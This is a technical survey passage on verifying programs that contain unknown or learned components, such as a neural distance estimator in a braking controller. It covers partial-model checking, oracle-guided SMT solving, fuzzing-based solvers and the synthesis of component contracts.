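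Suppose a car is standing 25 m from an obstacle and is required to brake now and release the brakes at the next step. The partial model represents this as a single state with a transition back to itself and an unknown label for braking. Cerrito and colleagues would find no completion that meets the requirement, since the label is either always true or always false. Bruns and Godefroid would find one by using two copies of the state, one in which the car brakes and one in which it doesn't. To match this completion, an estimator would have to report at most 30 m at first and more than 30 m at the next step, at the same distance, which a component with memory can do but a table of outputs cannot.

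That memory makes the problem harder. Godefroid and Piterman prove this by reducing realizability to it. Realizability here is the question of whether a program can choose its outputs, based on the inputs so far, so that every run satisfies an LTL formula, and it was already known to be 2EXPTIME-hard. In the reduction, the known labels represent the inputs and the unknown labels represent the outputs, so each completion is a strategy for choosing outputs. The earlier proof had used an automaton that can guess how a run will continue, but one completion has to work for all continuations. Tracking them all requires a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger.

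Godefroid and Piterman also study a weaker notion, in which unknown values can be filled in differently for each run. In their example, a label p is unknown in the first state, and the system then moves either to a state where p is true or to one where p is false. The property requires p to have the same value in the first two states. Each run can satisfy this separately, but no single value of p in the first state works for both runs. The foggy image had the same problem, since no single estimate suited both distances.

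| What the value of an unknown label may depend on | Does some completion work on every run? |
|---|---|
| Only the state | PSPACE-complete |
| The state and the run so far | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| The whole run, including its future | EXPSPACE-complete |

EXPSPACE-complete problems can require exponential memory. Complexity does not rise steadily down the table, because a component with information about the whole future would need no strategy for dealing with it.

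For a network with fixed weights and no memory, the notion used by Cerrito and colleagues fits best, provided that the state includes the network's whole input. For a language model that receives the conversation so far, the value should be able to depend on the run. An engineer who is unsure can use a more generous notion, because a "no" under it rules out more components and so also holds under the stricter ones. All three notions give the same answer for a safety property that only restricts the labels within each state, like the braking property, because a value that is acceptable on one visit to a state is acceptable on every visit.

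Cerrito and colleagues also describe a method for finding completions. It searches for a run with a given property and fills in a label only when the run requires it, leaving the designer free to choose the rest. To decide EA, the method generates all the completions in which some run violates the property and looks for a completion missing from this list. They left implementation and experiments to later work. They point out that some completions may be unrealistic and that experts in the application may have to say which are worth considering.

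### Who fills in the model

Goranko (2020), in *Model checking and model synthesis from partial models*, named the existential reading after the task of model synthesis and the universal reading after model checking. In model synthesis, some admissible extension of the partial model must satisfy the specification, and in model checking all of them must. Cerrito and colleagues add that the verifier completes the model under the existential reading, while another agent, possibly an adversarial one, completes it under the universal reading.

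This helps an engineer decide what to do about an "unknown". An engineer who has not yet commissioned the estimator for e = 15 can still influence how the model is completed, for instance by requiring an error of at most 10 m at short distances. One who receives a finished estimator from a supplier cannot, and should treat the same "unknown" as a failure until more is known.

A learned component is trained to fit its data, not to cause a crash or to satisfy the safety proof. That data may contain few of the situations in which the safety property matters, so the universal reading is still the safer assumption, even when no adversary is involved.

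### An always-right and an always-wrong classifier

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, used a similar pair of extremes to look for faults in a simulated car with a learned image classifier. The car measures distances of up to 30 m by radar. Beyond that, it relies on a camera and the classifier, which puts the emergency braking system into warning mode if it detects an obstacle. The car starts at 0 to 40 mph, between 0 and 60 m behind a stationary vehicle that it must never hit. Searching every possible image is infeasible because there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

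Their method divides the work as follows:

1. Replace the classifier by one that is always right, and find the combinations of speed and distance for which the car avoids a collision.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Select the combinations that are safe with the always-right classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the region of uncertainty.
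4. Search for pictures in this region that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system with those pictures to see whether the mistakes cause a collision.

If the car crashes even with the always-right classifier, better image recognition cannot prevent the crash. Such cases correspond to "false", and the region of uncertainty to "unknown". Dreossi and colleagues can turn some of the "unknown" cases into confirmed failures of the installed system by testing the real classifier in that region.

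They tested AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on pictures of a car on a desert road. They varied the car's position across the road, its distance and the brightness. From 1,000 sampled pictures they built a simple approximation of AlexNet's behaviour, which disagreed with AlexNet on about 9% of 300 further pictures. It showed that AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then simulated cases from the region of uncertainty and computed a robustness value for each, which is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it:

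| Initial speed | Initial distance | Position of the car ahead | Robustness | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | middle of the road | −24.60 | yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | middle of the road | −23.86 | yes |
| 31 mph | 56 m | middle of the road | −24.38 | yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | right side | 9.09 | no |
| 31 mph | 56 m | left side | 12.41 | no |

At the same speed and distance, moving the car ahead to a side of the road where AlexNet recognised it prevented the collision. Some of the classifier's mistakes were harmless. Three other candidates from the region, at 28 mph and 50 m, 24 mph and 35 m, and 25 mph and 45 m, did not lead to a collision. Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car in one isolated picture, but that car was 4.88 m away, where the braking system doesn't use the classifier. A search of the classifier alone would have reported this mistake along with the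 dangerous ones.

In another experiment, a network had to detect cows on the road in a driving simulator. It classified about 95% of the validation images correctly. Dreossi and colleagues directly simulated images that the network got wrong, without using the two extreme classifiers. Most of these images led to a collision with the cow.

The method finds failures but does not prove their absence, because it samples speeds, distances and pictures. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the method could provide proofs if a verifier proved the property for the two extreme systems and a systematic search covered the whole region of uncertainty.

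Another difficulty is that an always-wrong classifier is not necessarily the worst one. In their braking study there is always a vehicle ahead, so an always-wrong classifier never gives a warning, which is plausibly the worst case. But suppose a program uses one camera frame to decide whether to brake and the next to decide whether to cut the engine power, and the two decisions must agree. With an obstacle ahead, an always-right classifier outputs "yes" twice and an always-wrong one outputs "no" twice, so the decisions agree either way. The region of uncertainty is then empty, even though the program would violate the property with a classifier that is wrong about only one of the frames. The pessimistic completion of Bruns and Godefroid avoids this mistake because it sets each unknown label separately to the value that counts against the property. A proof based on two extreme classifiers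 would first have to show that every other classifier gives a result between theirs.

### From "unknown" to a probability

Recent work often replaces the third answer with a probability. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses recorded sensor readings to measure how often a perception network gives each output in each state of the system. It builds a separate model for each environmental condition. Combining these frequencies with models of the controller and the vehicle's motion gives a Markov chain, in which every transition has a probability. A verifier can then compute the probability of reaching an error state. If the estimator in the braking program reported more than 30 m in 2% of the pictures taken at 18 m, the label for braking at 18 m would be "true with probability 0.98" instead of "unknown".

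*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* argues that contracts cannot measure how safe a system is when its components break them. A probability gives the engineer more information than "unknown", but the frequencies behind it describe one network on one set of data, so they are closer to a single interpretation than to the full range that a specification allows. If the network changes or the recorded data are unrepresentative, the computed probability may be wrong, whereas a "true" for e = 10 holds for every estimator within the bound. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also builds its perception model from sample runs, but it addresses part of this problem by treating validation of the resulting guarantees in an offline deployment setting as a separate task.

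*ScenicProver* also divides the system and examines the learned part separately. It lets engineers prove properties of some components, test others as black boxes, and combine the results into a formally checked argument. In its examples, this gave stronger results than testing the whole system at once with the same amount of computation.

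## Using the component's observed outputs

For e = 15, the three-valued answer for the braking program was "unknown", because the specification does not determine whether the car brakes at 16 m to 20 m. If the estimator already exists, an engineer can run it at those distances. Each output rules out every interpretation that gives a different output for the same input. The argument for this approach is that the installed component has only one behaviour, so a verifier needs to consider alternatives only for inputs nobody has tested.

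### A solver that invents the hash function

Godefroid (2011), in *Higher-Order Test Generation*, applied this idea to test generation, the search for an input that makes a program reach a particular line, such as an error. The main example is a program with two inputs, x and y:

```
if (x == hash(y)) error();
```

The solver cannot analyse hash because its code is too complicated or unavailable. A tool could treat it as an uninterpreted function h and query an SMT solver for values that satisfy x = h(y). The solver may then set h(0) = 0 and return x = 0 and y = 0. This answer is correct for that h, but the real function probably returns something else for 0, and then the test misses the error. A Horn solver found the braking program "safe" in the same way, by setting h(d) = 0.

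Godefroid's solution is to quantify h universally, even though the goal is to find only one failing input. In slides on the same work, Godefroid writes the question as:

∀h ∃x ∃y (x = h(y))

This formula is true, and its proof contains a strategy for finding the inputs, which is to fix any y and set x to h(y). To follow it, the tool needs an actual value of h(y), which it can get by running the program. Suppose the first run used x = 33 and y = 42, and the tool recorded that hash(42) = 567. That run missed the error because 33 is not 567. The strategy then gives x = 567 and y = 42, which triggers the error.

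Verifiers had long quantified universally over unknown functions when proving programs safe. According to Godefroid, doing so when looking for a failure was new.

### A fault in every interpretation and an input that always fails

The hash program shows why the order of the quantifiers matters when one looks for faults. Write Fail(h, i) for "the program fails on input i if the component behaves like h". Two claims are easy to confuse:

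A fault under every interpretation: ∀h ∃i Fail(h, i)

An input that fails under every interpretation: ∃i ∀h Fail(h, i)

The hash program has a fault under every interpretation, because any hash function returns some value for y = 42, and x can equal that value. The engineer can therefore conclude that the program is "not safe" under the existential reading without running anything. However, no single input fails under every interpretation, because for any fixed x and y, some hash function returns a value other than x. The engineer knows that the program has a fault but has no test to demonstrate it.

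The recorded output supplies the test. It limits the claim to interpretations that agree with the observation:

∃x ∃y ∀h (h(42) = 567 → x = h(y))

This is true for x = 567 and y = 42. Since the real hash function is one of the interpretations with h(42) = 567, the test is certain to work.

The braking program can fall on either side of the distinction, depending on its specification:

| Program | Fault under every interpretation | Input that fails under every interpretation |
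|---|---|---|
| Error if x = hash(y) | yes | no |
| Braking, h(d) is at least d + 15 | yes | yes, any distance from 16 m to 20 m |
| Braking, e = 15 and h(19) + h(20) is at least 61 | yes | no |
| Braking, e = 15 | no | no |

When h(19) + h(20) must be at least 61, at least one of the two estimates exceeds 30, but it can be either. The engineer can find a distance at which the car fails by running the estimator just once, at 20 m. If the estimate is above 30, the car fails there. If it is 30 or less, h(19) must be at least 31, so the car fails at 19 m.

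For e = 15 alone, no such strategy exists, because the program is safe with h(d) = d. Whether it has a fault depends on the installed estimator. Godefroid gives a similar example, in which a program fails if h(x) = h(y) + 1. If h is constant, no inputs satisfy this condition, so the logic alone yields no test. But if earlier runs showed that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, then x = 1 and y = 0 trigger the failure.

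### Tests that first have to learn something

Test generators already ran programs before 2011. They commonly used concretization, which replaces a call that the solver cannot analyse with the value it returned in the last run. This finds the error in the hash program, but it can go wrong when a later condition depends on the same input:

```
if (x == hash(y)) {
    if (y == 10) error();
}
```

A run with x = 567 and y = 42 passes the outer test and fails the inner one. A tool that has replaced hash(y) with 567 predicts that x = 567 and y = 10 will reach the error. But changing y can change hash(y), so the new run fails the outer test unless hash(10) is also 567. The tool can avoid this mistake by keeping y at 42 whenever it uses the value 567, but then it cannot set y to 10 and finds no input that reaches the error.

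Higher-order test generation keeps h in the formula and derives the strategy "set y to 10 and x to h(10)". No run has produced h(10) yet, so the tool first runs the program with y = 10 to learn it. If h(10) is 66, the next test uses x = 66 and y = 10 and reaches the error. Godefroid proves that, given ideal solvers, this method finds a test whenever cautious concretization does, and the example shows that it sometimes finds one when cautious concretization cannot.

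Godefroid recommends applying the method to a few functions that the user names, rather than to every unknown operation in a large program. Excel executes nearly a billion machine instructions to open a 45,000-byte file, and recording all the relevant inputs and outputs would overwhelm the solver. Some calls, such as those to a random number generator, do not behave like functions of their visible inputs. Solvers also gave little help with extracting a strategy from a proof.

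One such use is testing programs that read source code, which often recognise keywords by their hash values. If the tool has recorded that the word "while" has the hash value 52, it can supply "while" whenever a branch requires 52. In a small experiment with Microsoft's test generator SAGE, a partial version of the method got tests past the keyword check of a simple parser, where ordinary test generation did no better than random inputs.

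### Satisfiability modulo oracles

Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, let the solver run the component itself. The user writes a formula and links some of its function symbols to oracles, which are components that the solver can run on chosen inputs without analysing their code. Let V(i, h) be the formula, for example "input i violates the safety property if the component behaves like h", and let A(h) mean that h agrees with all outputs recorded so far. In the basic version of the problem, the solver may give two definite answers:

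Unsatisfiable: no i and h make A(h) ∧ V(i, h) true

Satisfiable: ∃i ∀h (A(h) → V(i, h))

The test for "unsatisfiable" treats h existentially and lets the solver choose any values for the unobserved outputs. If the solver still cannot find a violation, the program is safe under every interpretation of h that agrees with the observed outputs. The test for "satisfiable" treats h universally and requires one input that causes a violation under every such interpretation. The real component is one of these interpretations, so either answer holds for it. If neither test succeeds, the solver has to run the component again.

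If the record contained two different outputs for the same input, no h would satisfy A(h), and both tests would succeed. Polgreen and colleagues prevent this by requiring each oracle to always return the same output for the same input. Further runs then never change a definite answer.

Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Ask an ordinary SMT solver for values that satisfy the formula and agree with the recorded outputs. If there are none, answer "unsatisfiable".
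2. Keep the inputs that the solver proposes, but replace its invented outputs by running the component. Record the new outputs.
3. If the formula is true with the real outputs, answer "satisfiable" and return the inputs. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

An invented output such as h(0) = 0 now does little harm, because the next step exposes it. Suppose hash(0) is actually 912. The solver can then choose x = 912 and y = 0, which is a real failing input. But it might instead try y = 1 with another invented output, and so on. Godefroid's strategy avoids this by specifying which value to look up and how to use it.

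### Five runs of the braking program

For the braking program with e = 15, the formula describes a violation that the specification allows:

0 ≤ d ≤ 20 ∧ h(d) > 30 ∧ d − 15 ≤ h(d) ≤ d + 15

The solver can propose only the five distances from 16 m to 20 m, because the specification rules out a violation at shorter ones. Suppose it first proposes d = 16 and h(16) = 31, but the estimator returns 19. The solver records h(16) = 19, which rules out the other 30 outputs that the specification allows at 16 m, and proposes another distance.

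If the estimator returns 30 or less at all five distances, no proposal remains and the answer is "unsatisfiable", which means that a car using this estimator brakes in time. The solver has only the error bound for the other 96 distances, but no output allowed there can cause a violation. If the estimator instead returns 33 at 20 m, the answer is "satisfiable" with d = 20. That one output proves that the program has a fault, whatever the estimator returns at other distances.

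The error bound reduces the number of runs needed to prove the program safe. Without any specification, the estimate could exceed 30 at every distance from 0 m to 20 m, so the engineer would need 21 runs.

Including the specification in the formula can also hide a failure. Suppose the estimator breaks its specification and returns 40 at 20 m. The car fails to brake, but the formula is false for d = 20 because 40 is more than 15 away from 20, so the solver may still answer "unsatisfiable". The tool should therefore check every recorded output against the specification and report any that breaks it. One such output also undermines the proof for distances from 0 m to 15 m, which relies on the error bound instead of runs of the estimator.

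### What Delphi solved

Polgreen and colleagues built a prototype called Delphi. One problem it solved was to find three prime numbers whose product is 76. The SMT solver CVC4 could not solve this when the formula defined "prime" recursively. Delphi used a separate program that tests whether a number is prime, and found the answer in less than a second.

In most of their experiments, the tool synthesizes a function that must work with the oracles. It makes an existential choice for the part that an engineer can still design and uses observed outputs for the part that already exists. In the braking program, the designed part could be the braking threshold. The universal reading requires a threshold of at least 35 m for e = 15. If none of the five observed estimates exceeds 33 m, a threshold of 33 m is enough for the installed estimator.

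They gave each tool 600 seconds per problem:

| Problems | Number | Solved by Delphi with oracles | Solved by CVC4 without oracles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime, square and triangular numbers | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Changing one image into another | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Controllers that keep a system stable | 112 | 104 | 16 |
| Controllers that keep a system safe | 112 | 31 | 0 |
| Functions described by examples | 150 | 148 | 150 |

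Only the 12 number problems test satisfiability. The others test synthesis, and some of the controller problems may have no solution. The oracles were ordinary programs, such as routines that check stability or compare two images. The results therefore show that running code can replace difficult reasoning about it, but not how the method performs with a learned component.

Two widely usable tools have since adopted the idea. *UCLID5* (Polgreen, Cheang and colleagues, 2022) added oracle functions to a verifier for models of hardware and software, so that the user can link a function to an external program. The solver cvc5 has a similar command. According to its documentation (Docs.rs, *declare_oracle_fun*), the command is experimental, and oracle functions are implicitly universally quantified when the solver decides whether an input is satisfiable.

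### Adding a fuzzer

In Delphi, each run of the component rules out wrong outputs for only one input. If a failure requires a rare input, the solver may make many proposals before reaching it. Other tools look for such inputs by fuzzing, which runs a program on many varied inputs and creates more from those that reach new parts of the code.

An early example is Colossus, presented by Pandey and colleagues in 2019 and described in Roy's *Analysis of Incomplete Programs*. It first tries the values from the last run, as concretization does. If these don't lead to the desired branch, it passes the original conditions to a fuzzer, which can change the inputs and run the unknown functions again. In one example, a program multiplies its input by 3, rounds up, adds 3 and cubes the sum, and the branch requires a result of 216. The recorded input 0 gives 27, so concretization would fail. The fuzzer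 finds the input 1, which gives 3, then 6, then 216. Colossus improved branch coverage by about 67% over concretization.

*Satisfiability Modulo Fuzzing* (Muduli and Roy, 2022) combines the two methods more closely in a solver called Sādhak. A fuzzer handles the calls to the unknown component, while an SMT solver handles the rest of the formula. If their results conflict, the solver sends the fuzzer the condition responsible. One such condition can rule out a large set of inputs, whereas a recorded output applies to only one input.

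In their example, the task is to find x and y such that x is greater than y and f(x, y) lies strictly between 255 and 65,536. The task also includes finding three powers of two, each greater than 1, whose product is 64. The function f multiplies its inputs, but neither the solver nor the fuzzer has this information.

| Round | The fuzzer's x and y | Output of f | Condition passed to the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
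| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | x is greater than y |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0 | the output is above 255 |
| 3 | 65,536 and 1 | 65,536 | the output is below 65,536 |
| 4 | 256 and 1 | 256 | none |

In the fourth round, the solver adds the powers 2, 8 and 4, which solves the problem. The fuzzer never has to search for them, which helps because random search is poor at satisfying many exact conditions at once. Sādhak took 5.6 seconds. Delphi and a version of Sādhak that used only the fuzzer both failed to solve the problem in 600 seconds.

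Muduli and Roy then compared the tools on 107 problems, of which they had created 95 and taken 12 from the Delphi study:

| Tool | Problems solved within 600 seconds |
|---|---|
| Sādhak | 101 |
| Sādhak with the fuzzer only | 73 |
| Delphi, translating formulas into single bits | 62 |
| Delphi, using an SMT solver | 34 |

On the problems that both Sādhak and the better version of Delphi solved, Sādhak was on average 14.6 times faster.

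These figures measure how well the tools find solutions, which in verification means finding faults. Sādhak is sound but incomplete. Any solution it returns works with the real component, because the fuzzer has run it. But it returns "unsatisfiable" only if the solver's part of the formula is contradictory whatever the component returns, and "unknown" if time runs out. Muduli and Roy left problems with such contradictions out of the comparison. For a braking program whose estimator is safe at all five distances, Delphi would prove safety after five runs, while Sādhak's fuzzer would keep looking for a violation until the time limit.

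Muduli and Roy mention calls to deep learning models as one reason to build such a solver, and Roy's slides list a machine learning model as a possible component. But the unknown functions in the experiments came from the C standard library, definitions that the researchers had removed from existing problems, and similar sources. The same success rate may not hold for a large neural network, which is slower to run and takes far more inputs.

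More recent tools divide the work in the same way for related problems. *Scalable SMT Sampling for Floating-point Formulas via Coverage-guided Fuzzing* introduces JFSampler, which produces many different solutions to a formula about floating-point numbers. JFSampler builds on another incomplete solver, which turns the formula into a program and uses a fuzzer to search for an input that reaches a certain line.

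Language models now supply some of the proposals. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) describes several tools of this kind, including LLM-Sym, which translates the conditions along a program path into input for Z3. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) uses an SMT solver for paths with numerical conditions and a language model for paths whose conditions depend more on meaning. In these tools the language model assists the analysis rather than being the component analyzed. If the tool runs the program to confirm each test, a wrong proposal only wastes time, but failing to find a test still does not prove that none exists.

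### When no finite number of runs is enough

Polgreen and colleagues prove that their algorithm always stops if the oracle has finitely many possible inputs and the rest of the formula belongs to a decidable theory. In the worst case, it runs the component on every input and obtains a complete table of its outputs. If the inputs are unbounded integers, the algorithm may run forever.

The braking program needed only five runs because its distances were whole numbers. If the distance and the estimate can be any real numbers, again with e = 15, the estimate can exceed 30 at any distance above 15 m, so the engineer has to rule out failures at every point from there to 20 m. Suppose the car has braked correctly at a million of these distances, but 17.3 m was not one of them. An interpretation with h(17.3) = 31 agrees with all the recorded outputs and stays within the error bound, but under it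 the car fails to brake at 17.3 m. The same argument applies to any finite set of correct runs, so no such set can prove that the program is safe, although a single failed run would prove that it has a fault.

A further assumption can change this. Suppose the estimate changes by at most L metres when the distance changes by 1 m. If the estimator returns v at distance q, and v is at most 30, the estimate cannot exceed 30 at any distance within (30 − v)/L of q. For L = 2, two runs can then be enough:

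- If h(17) = 26, there are 4 m to spare, so the estimate stays at or below 30 from 15 m to 19 m.
- If h(19.5) = 28.5, there are 1.5 m to spare, which covers the distances from 18.75 m to 20.25 m.

Together they cover the whole critical range. In general, if the estimate always stays at least m metres below the threshold, 5L/(2m) evenly spaced runs, rounded up, are enough. For L = 2 and m = 1, that is five runs.

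The number of runs needed grows without limit as the margin m shrinks. For example, an estimator with h(d) = d + 10 is safe, but its estimate reaches exactly 30 at 20 m. With L = 2, each run below 20 m covers only half of the remaining distance to 20 m, and a run at 20 m covers only that point, so no finite set of runs covers the whole range, even though the program is safe and the assumption about L is true.

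The engineer also has to justify L. Measuring changes in the estimate between observed distances is not enough, because the estimate could jump and return to normal between two neighbouring measurements. Analysing the network's weights might establish a bound, but the component would then no longer be an oracle in the strict sense. If the bound comes from experience alone, the safety proof is no more reliable than that experience.

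A computer can represent only finitely many numbers in this range, so in principle the engineer could test every one. There are about 3.1 million 32-bit floating-point numbers above 15 and up to 20, and testing them all at a thousand runs per second takes less than an hour. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ 64-bit numbers in the same range, and testing them all would take more than 50 years even at a million runs per second.

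A more serious obstacle is that learned components rarely take a single number as input. A camera-based estimator receives an image, and an obstacle 20 m away can produce many different images. Running the estimator on one image at 20 m shows the outcome only for that image. The five runs are sufficient only if the estimate depends on distance alone. Otherwise, the engineer must cover all the relevant images at each distance, and testing a sample of them can give at most a statistical guarantee.

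A language model that samples its replies is not a function of its prompt, so it may reply differently the next time it gets the same prompt. An observed failure still proves that the failure can happen, but a safety proof cannot rely on an observed success.

### Evaluating many inputs at once

The computation needed to run a component on one input at a time is also a problem in neurosymbolic programming, which combines neural networks with ordinary programs. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes a search for all the inputs on which a known program gives a certain result. The search fixes the inputs one by one and, after each choice, calls a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". When the procedure returns "no" before every input is fixed, the search can skip all the combinations that share the inputs fixed so far. If it always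 returns "unknown" until every input is fixed, the search takes as much computation as testing every combination.

*DPNL* (2026) obtains a basic version of this procedure automatically by running the program with some of its inputs not yet set. Such a run may not reach a definite answer, but several correct procedures can be combined without introducing errors. The search can therefore start with the procedure that needs the least computation and use a more demanding one only when necessary.

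A similar evaluation would prove the braking program safe for real-valued distances if it showed in one step that the estimate is at most 28 for every distance from 15 m to 20 m. The proof wouldn't need a separate bound on how fast h changes. But a component behind an ordinary interface accepts only one complete input at a time, so the verifier needs access to the network's weights to evaluate it on a whole range.

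## Inferring the condition the component must meet

For the braking program with e = 15, the two readings give opposite verdicts. Neither verdict helps an engineer who has to order an estimator, because the supplier needs a requirement to meet. Some researchers therefore want the verifier to infer a condition on the component that describes which interpretations make the program safe. For the braking program, the condition is that h(d) is at most 30 whenever d is at most 20.

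In *Maximal Specification Synthesis*, Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel (2016) take this approach to programs that call unknown procedures. They look for the weakest assumptions about the procedures that still make the program correct. They argue that unnecessarily strong assumptions are harmful because someone who reuses them to verify another program may miss real bugs.

### The weakest sufficient condition

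A condition on h is sufficient if the program is safe under every interpretation that meets it. It is the weakest sufficient condition if every other sufficient condition implies it, so it excludes only unsafe interpretations. The condition "h(d) is within 10 of d" is sufficient but not the weakest. It excludes an estimator that returns 5 at 20 m, although the car would still brake in time, and it limits errors at 80 m, which do not affect the property.

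The universal reading holds if the specification implies the weakest condition, and the existential reading holds if at least one interpretation meets both the specification and that condition. For e = 15, the specification still needs limits at five distances: the estimator may overestimate by at most 14 m at 16 m, 13 m at 17 m, 12 m at 18 m, 11 m at 19 m and 10 m at 20 m. An engineer can include these limits in the order to the supplier.

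A solver can compute the condition by abduction, which finds a missing assumption that makes a conclusion follow. Write R(d, x) for the unknown condition on a distance d and its estimate x. It has to make this formula true for all values:

(R(d, x) ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 100 ∧ (brake ↔ x ≤ 30)) → (d > 20 ∨ brake)

The weakest R requires the rest of the formula to hold for every value of the variables that R does not mention. Here the only such variable is brake:

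∀brake ((0 ≤ d ≤ 100 ∧ (brake ↔ x ≤ 30)) → (d > 20 ∨ brake))

This simplifies to "if 0 ≤ d ≤ 20, then x ≤ 30". Quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula without its quantifiers, does this step automatically for linear arithmetic. Its worst-case running time is more than exponential, and Albarghouthi and colleagues had to simplify the raw formulas heavily before their solver could handle them.

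The computation assumes that the program is correct, so the component must compensate for any mistake in it. Suppose someone types the braking threshold as 3 m instead of 30 m. The weakest condition is then that h(d) is at most 3 whenever d is at most 20, so the estimator would have to underestimate a distance of 20 m by at least 17 m. If the specification includes an error bound of 15 m, the tool can report that no allowed estimator meets this condition. Without an error bound, the tool returns the condition with no warning, and someone has to read it to notice the mistake.

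### Searching for a contract and proving the program under it

Inference uses both kinds of quantifier. If A is the contract, the tool has to establish:

∃A (∃h A(h) ∧ ∀h (A(h) → Safe(h)))

The search for a contract A is existential because the tool may choose any contract that works. The proof under that contract is universal because the program must be safe with every component that meets it. The condition ∃h A(h) excludes contradictory contracts.

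If any condition can serve as a contract, this formula is true exactly when some safe interpretation exists, since A could describe that one interpretation and nothing else. Finding a contract therefore proves no more about the installed component than the existential reading does. It does give the engineer a contract to check the component against, and the component is more likely to pass a weak one. Angelic verification also searches for assumptions, but uses them to decide which alarms to report.

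Albarghouthi and colleagues find contracts by repeatedly correcting them. In one of their examples, a variable l starts at 0, and each iteration of a loop sets l to lock(l), where lock is an unknown procedure, and then asserts that l equals 1.

1. The tool starts with no restriction on lock. The verifier finds a failing run in which the first call returns 0.
2. Abduction on this run gives the contract "lock returns 1 if its input is 0".
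3. The verifier finds a longer failing run, in which the second call receives 1 and returns 0.
4. Abduction on both runs gives "lock always returns 1". The verifier proves the program under this contract for any number of rounds, and the search ends.

They also tried the method on six Windows device drivers from a verification competition. The drivers came with handwritten stand-ins for four operating-system routines and for the code that sets initial values. The researchers deleted the stand-ins and used the tool to infer contracts, which took between 0.03 and 184 seconds each. They then compared the contracts for the operating-system routines with the deleted code by hand. Each of these contracts allowed all the behaviour of the original stand-in, and some allowed more.

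The method depends on a separate verifier to handle loops. Prabhu, Fedyukovich and colleagues (2021), in *Specification Synthesis with Constrained Horn Clauses*, search for the contracts and the loop invariants together. The program in their example sets x to 19, adds the result of an unknown function f to x any number of times, sets y to the result of another unknown function g, and asserts that y is at least x. An ordinary Horn solver returns the contract "false" for both functions, which makes the program trivially safe because no call ever returns. To exclude such answers, their tool, HornSpec, requires every contract to allow some output and every step before the assertion to remain possible. It then finds that f must return at most 0 and g at least 19, with the invariant that x is at most 19. HornSpec found weakest contracts for 54 of 65 benchmark problems. Two versions of the tool,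 each using a different general-purpose solver for the same step, found them for 21 and 5.

### Why several components have no unique weakest condition

Suppose a second network looks at the road surface and chooses the braking threshold t, so that the car brakes if h(d) is at most t. The program is safe if h(d) ≤ t whenever d is at most 20. This is the unique weakest condition on the two networks together, but it can only be checked with both of them present. Two suppliers working separately each need a contract of their own, such as:

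- The estimate is at most 30 whenever d is at most 20, and the threshold is at least 30.
- The estimate is at most 35 whenever d is at most 20, and the threshold is at least 35.

In both cases, neither contract can become weaker unless the other becomes stronger. The same is true for any other number in place of 30 or 35, so there are many best answers and no logical reason to prefer one. Albarghouthi and colleagues call such a set of contracts maximal, and they look for only one.

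Their algorithm starts from a single combination of outputs and weakens one contract at a time. If it starts with an estimate of 28 and a threshold of 33, it first holds the threshold at 33 and finds that the estimate may be anything up to 33. It then holds that contract fixed and finds that the threshold must be at least 33. If it had started with a threshold of 30, both limits would have been 30. The starting point therefore determines how much error each supplier may make, although an engineer would rather base that on which network is easier to improve.

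A single component can cause the same problem if the program calls it more than once. Prabhu and colleagues give a program that calls f twice and asserts that the two results are equal. If a contract can only restrict the result of each call separately, "f returns 4" and "f returns 7" are both maximal. Such a contract cannot express the actual requirement, which links the two calls. Their program also stops early if the first result is 5, so "f returns 5" is maximal too, but under that contract the program never reaches the assertion.

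Some weakest conditions cannot be written as a finite formula in the logic being used. If a program fails whenever one output is exactly 1 greater than another, a maximal contract could allow, for every even integer, the real numbers above it up to and including the next odd integer. Albarghouthi and colleagues show that no finite formula in linear real arithmetic describes this set.

### Using tests to rule out contracts

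The existing component may violate a contract inferred only from the calling program. Elrond, the tool presented in *Data-Driven Abductive Inference of Library Specifications* (Zhou, Dickerson and colleagues, 2021), therefore also runs the component. It infers contracts for libraries whose code is unavailable.

One of their programs joins two stacks using a stack library. The requirement is that the result contains exactly the elements of the two inputs and that its top element was on top of one of them. The contracts use two basic statements, "u is on top of s" and "u is in s". To the solver these are unrelated symbols, so it may report a violation involving a stack whose top element is not in the stack. Elrond deals with this in a loop:

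1. Random tests run the library. The contracts must allow everything the library is seen to do.
2. The solver looks for a violation of the requirement that the current contracts allow.
3. Elrond tries to turn the violation into an actual failing input. If it succeeds, the program has a bug.
4. If it fails, the violation is probably impossible with the real library, and the contracts must exclude it. A learning algorithm fits new contracts that separate the allowed behaviour from the excluded behaviour.

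Contracts learned from tests can be too narrow. If all the tested estimates in the braking program were within 3 m of the true distance, the learner might infer the contract "the error is at most 3 m". The proof would succeed, but a later estimator with an error of 5 m would violate the contract even though the car would still be safe. Elrond therefore runs a second loop, in which the solver searches for safe behaviour that the contracts forbid and the learner widens the contracts to include it. The loop ends when the solver finds no more.

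Zhou and colleagues report that Elrond found the weakest contracts for the vast majority of their benchmark programs within an hour. These contracts are the weakest relative to the basic statements that the user supplies and the form of contract that the tool considers. Uppar and colleagues point out that the user also has to supply the invariants for recursive programs.

### Proving the program and testing the library

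Uppar and colleagues' tool Dualis removes this restriction by finding the invariants along with the contracts. A Horn-clause solver proposes contracts and invariants under which the calling program is provably correct. A fuzzer then runs the library and looks for calls that break the contracts. Each such call becomes an example that the next contracts must allow. These steps repeat until the fuzzer finds no violation within its time limit.

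If the solver proposes the contract "false", the first call that returns refutes it. A solver that allows only the examples it has received so far could still progress slowly, because the fuzzer would keep finding new ones. Dualis therefore uses learning algorithms biased toward short, general conditions.

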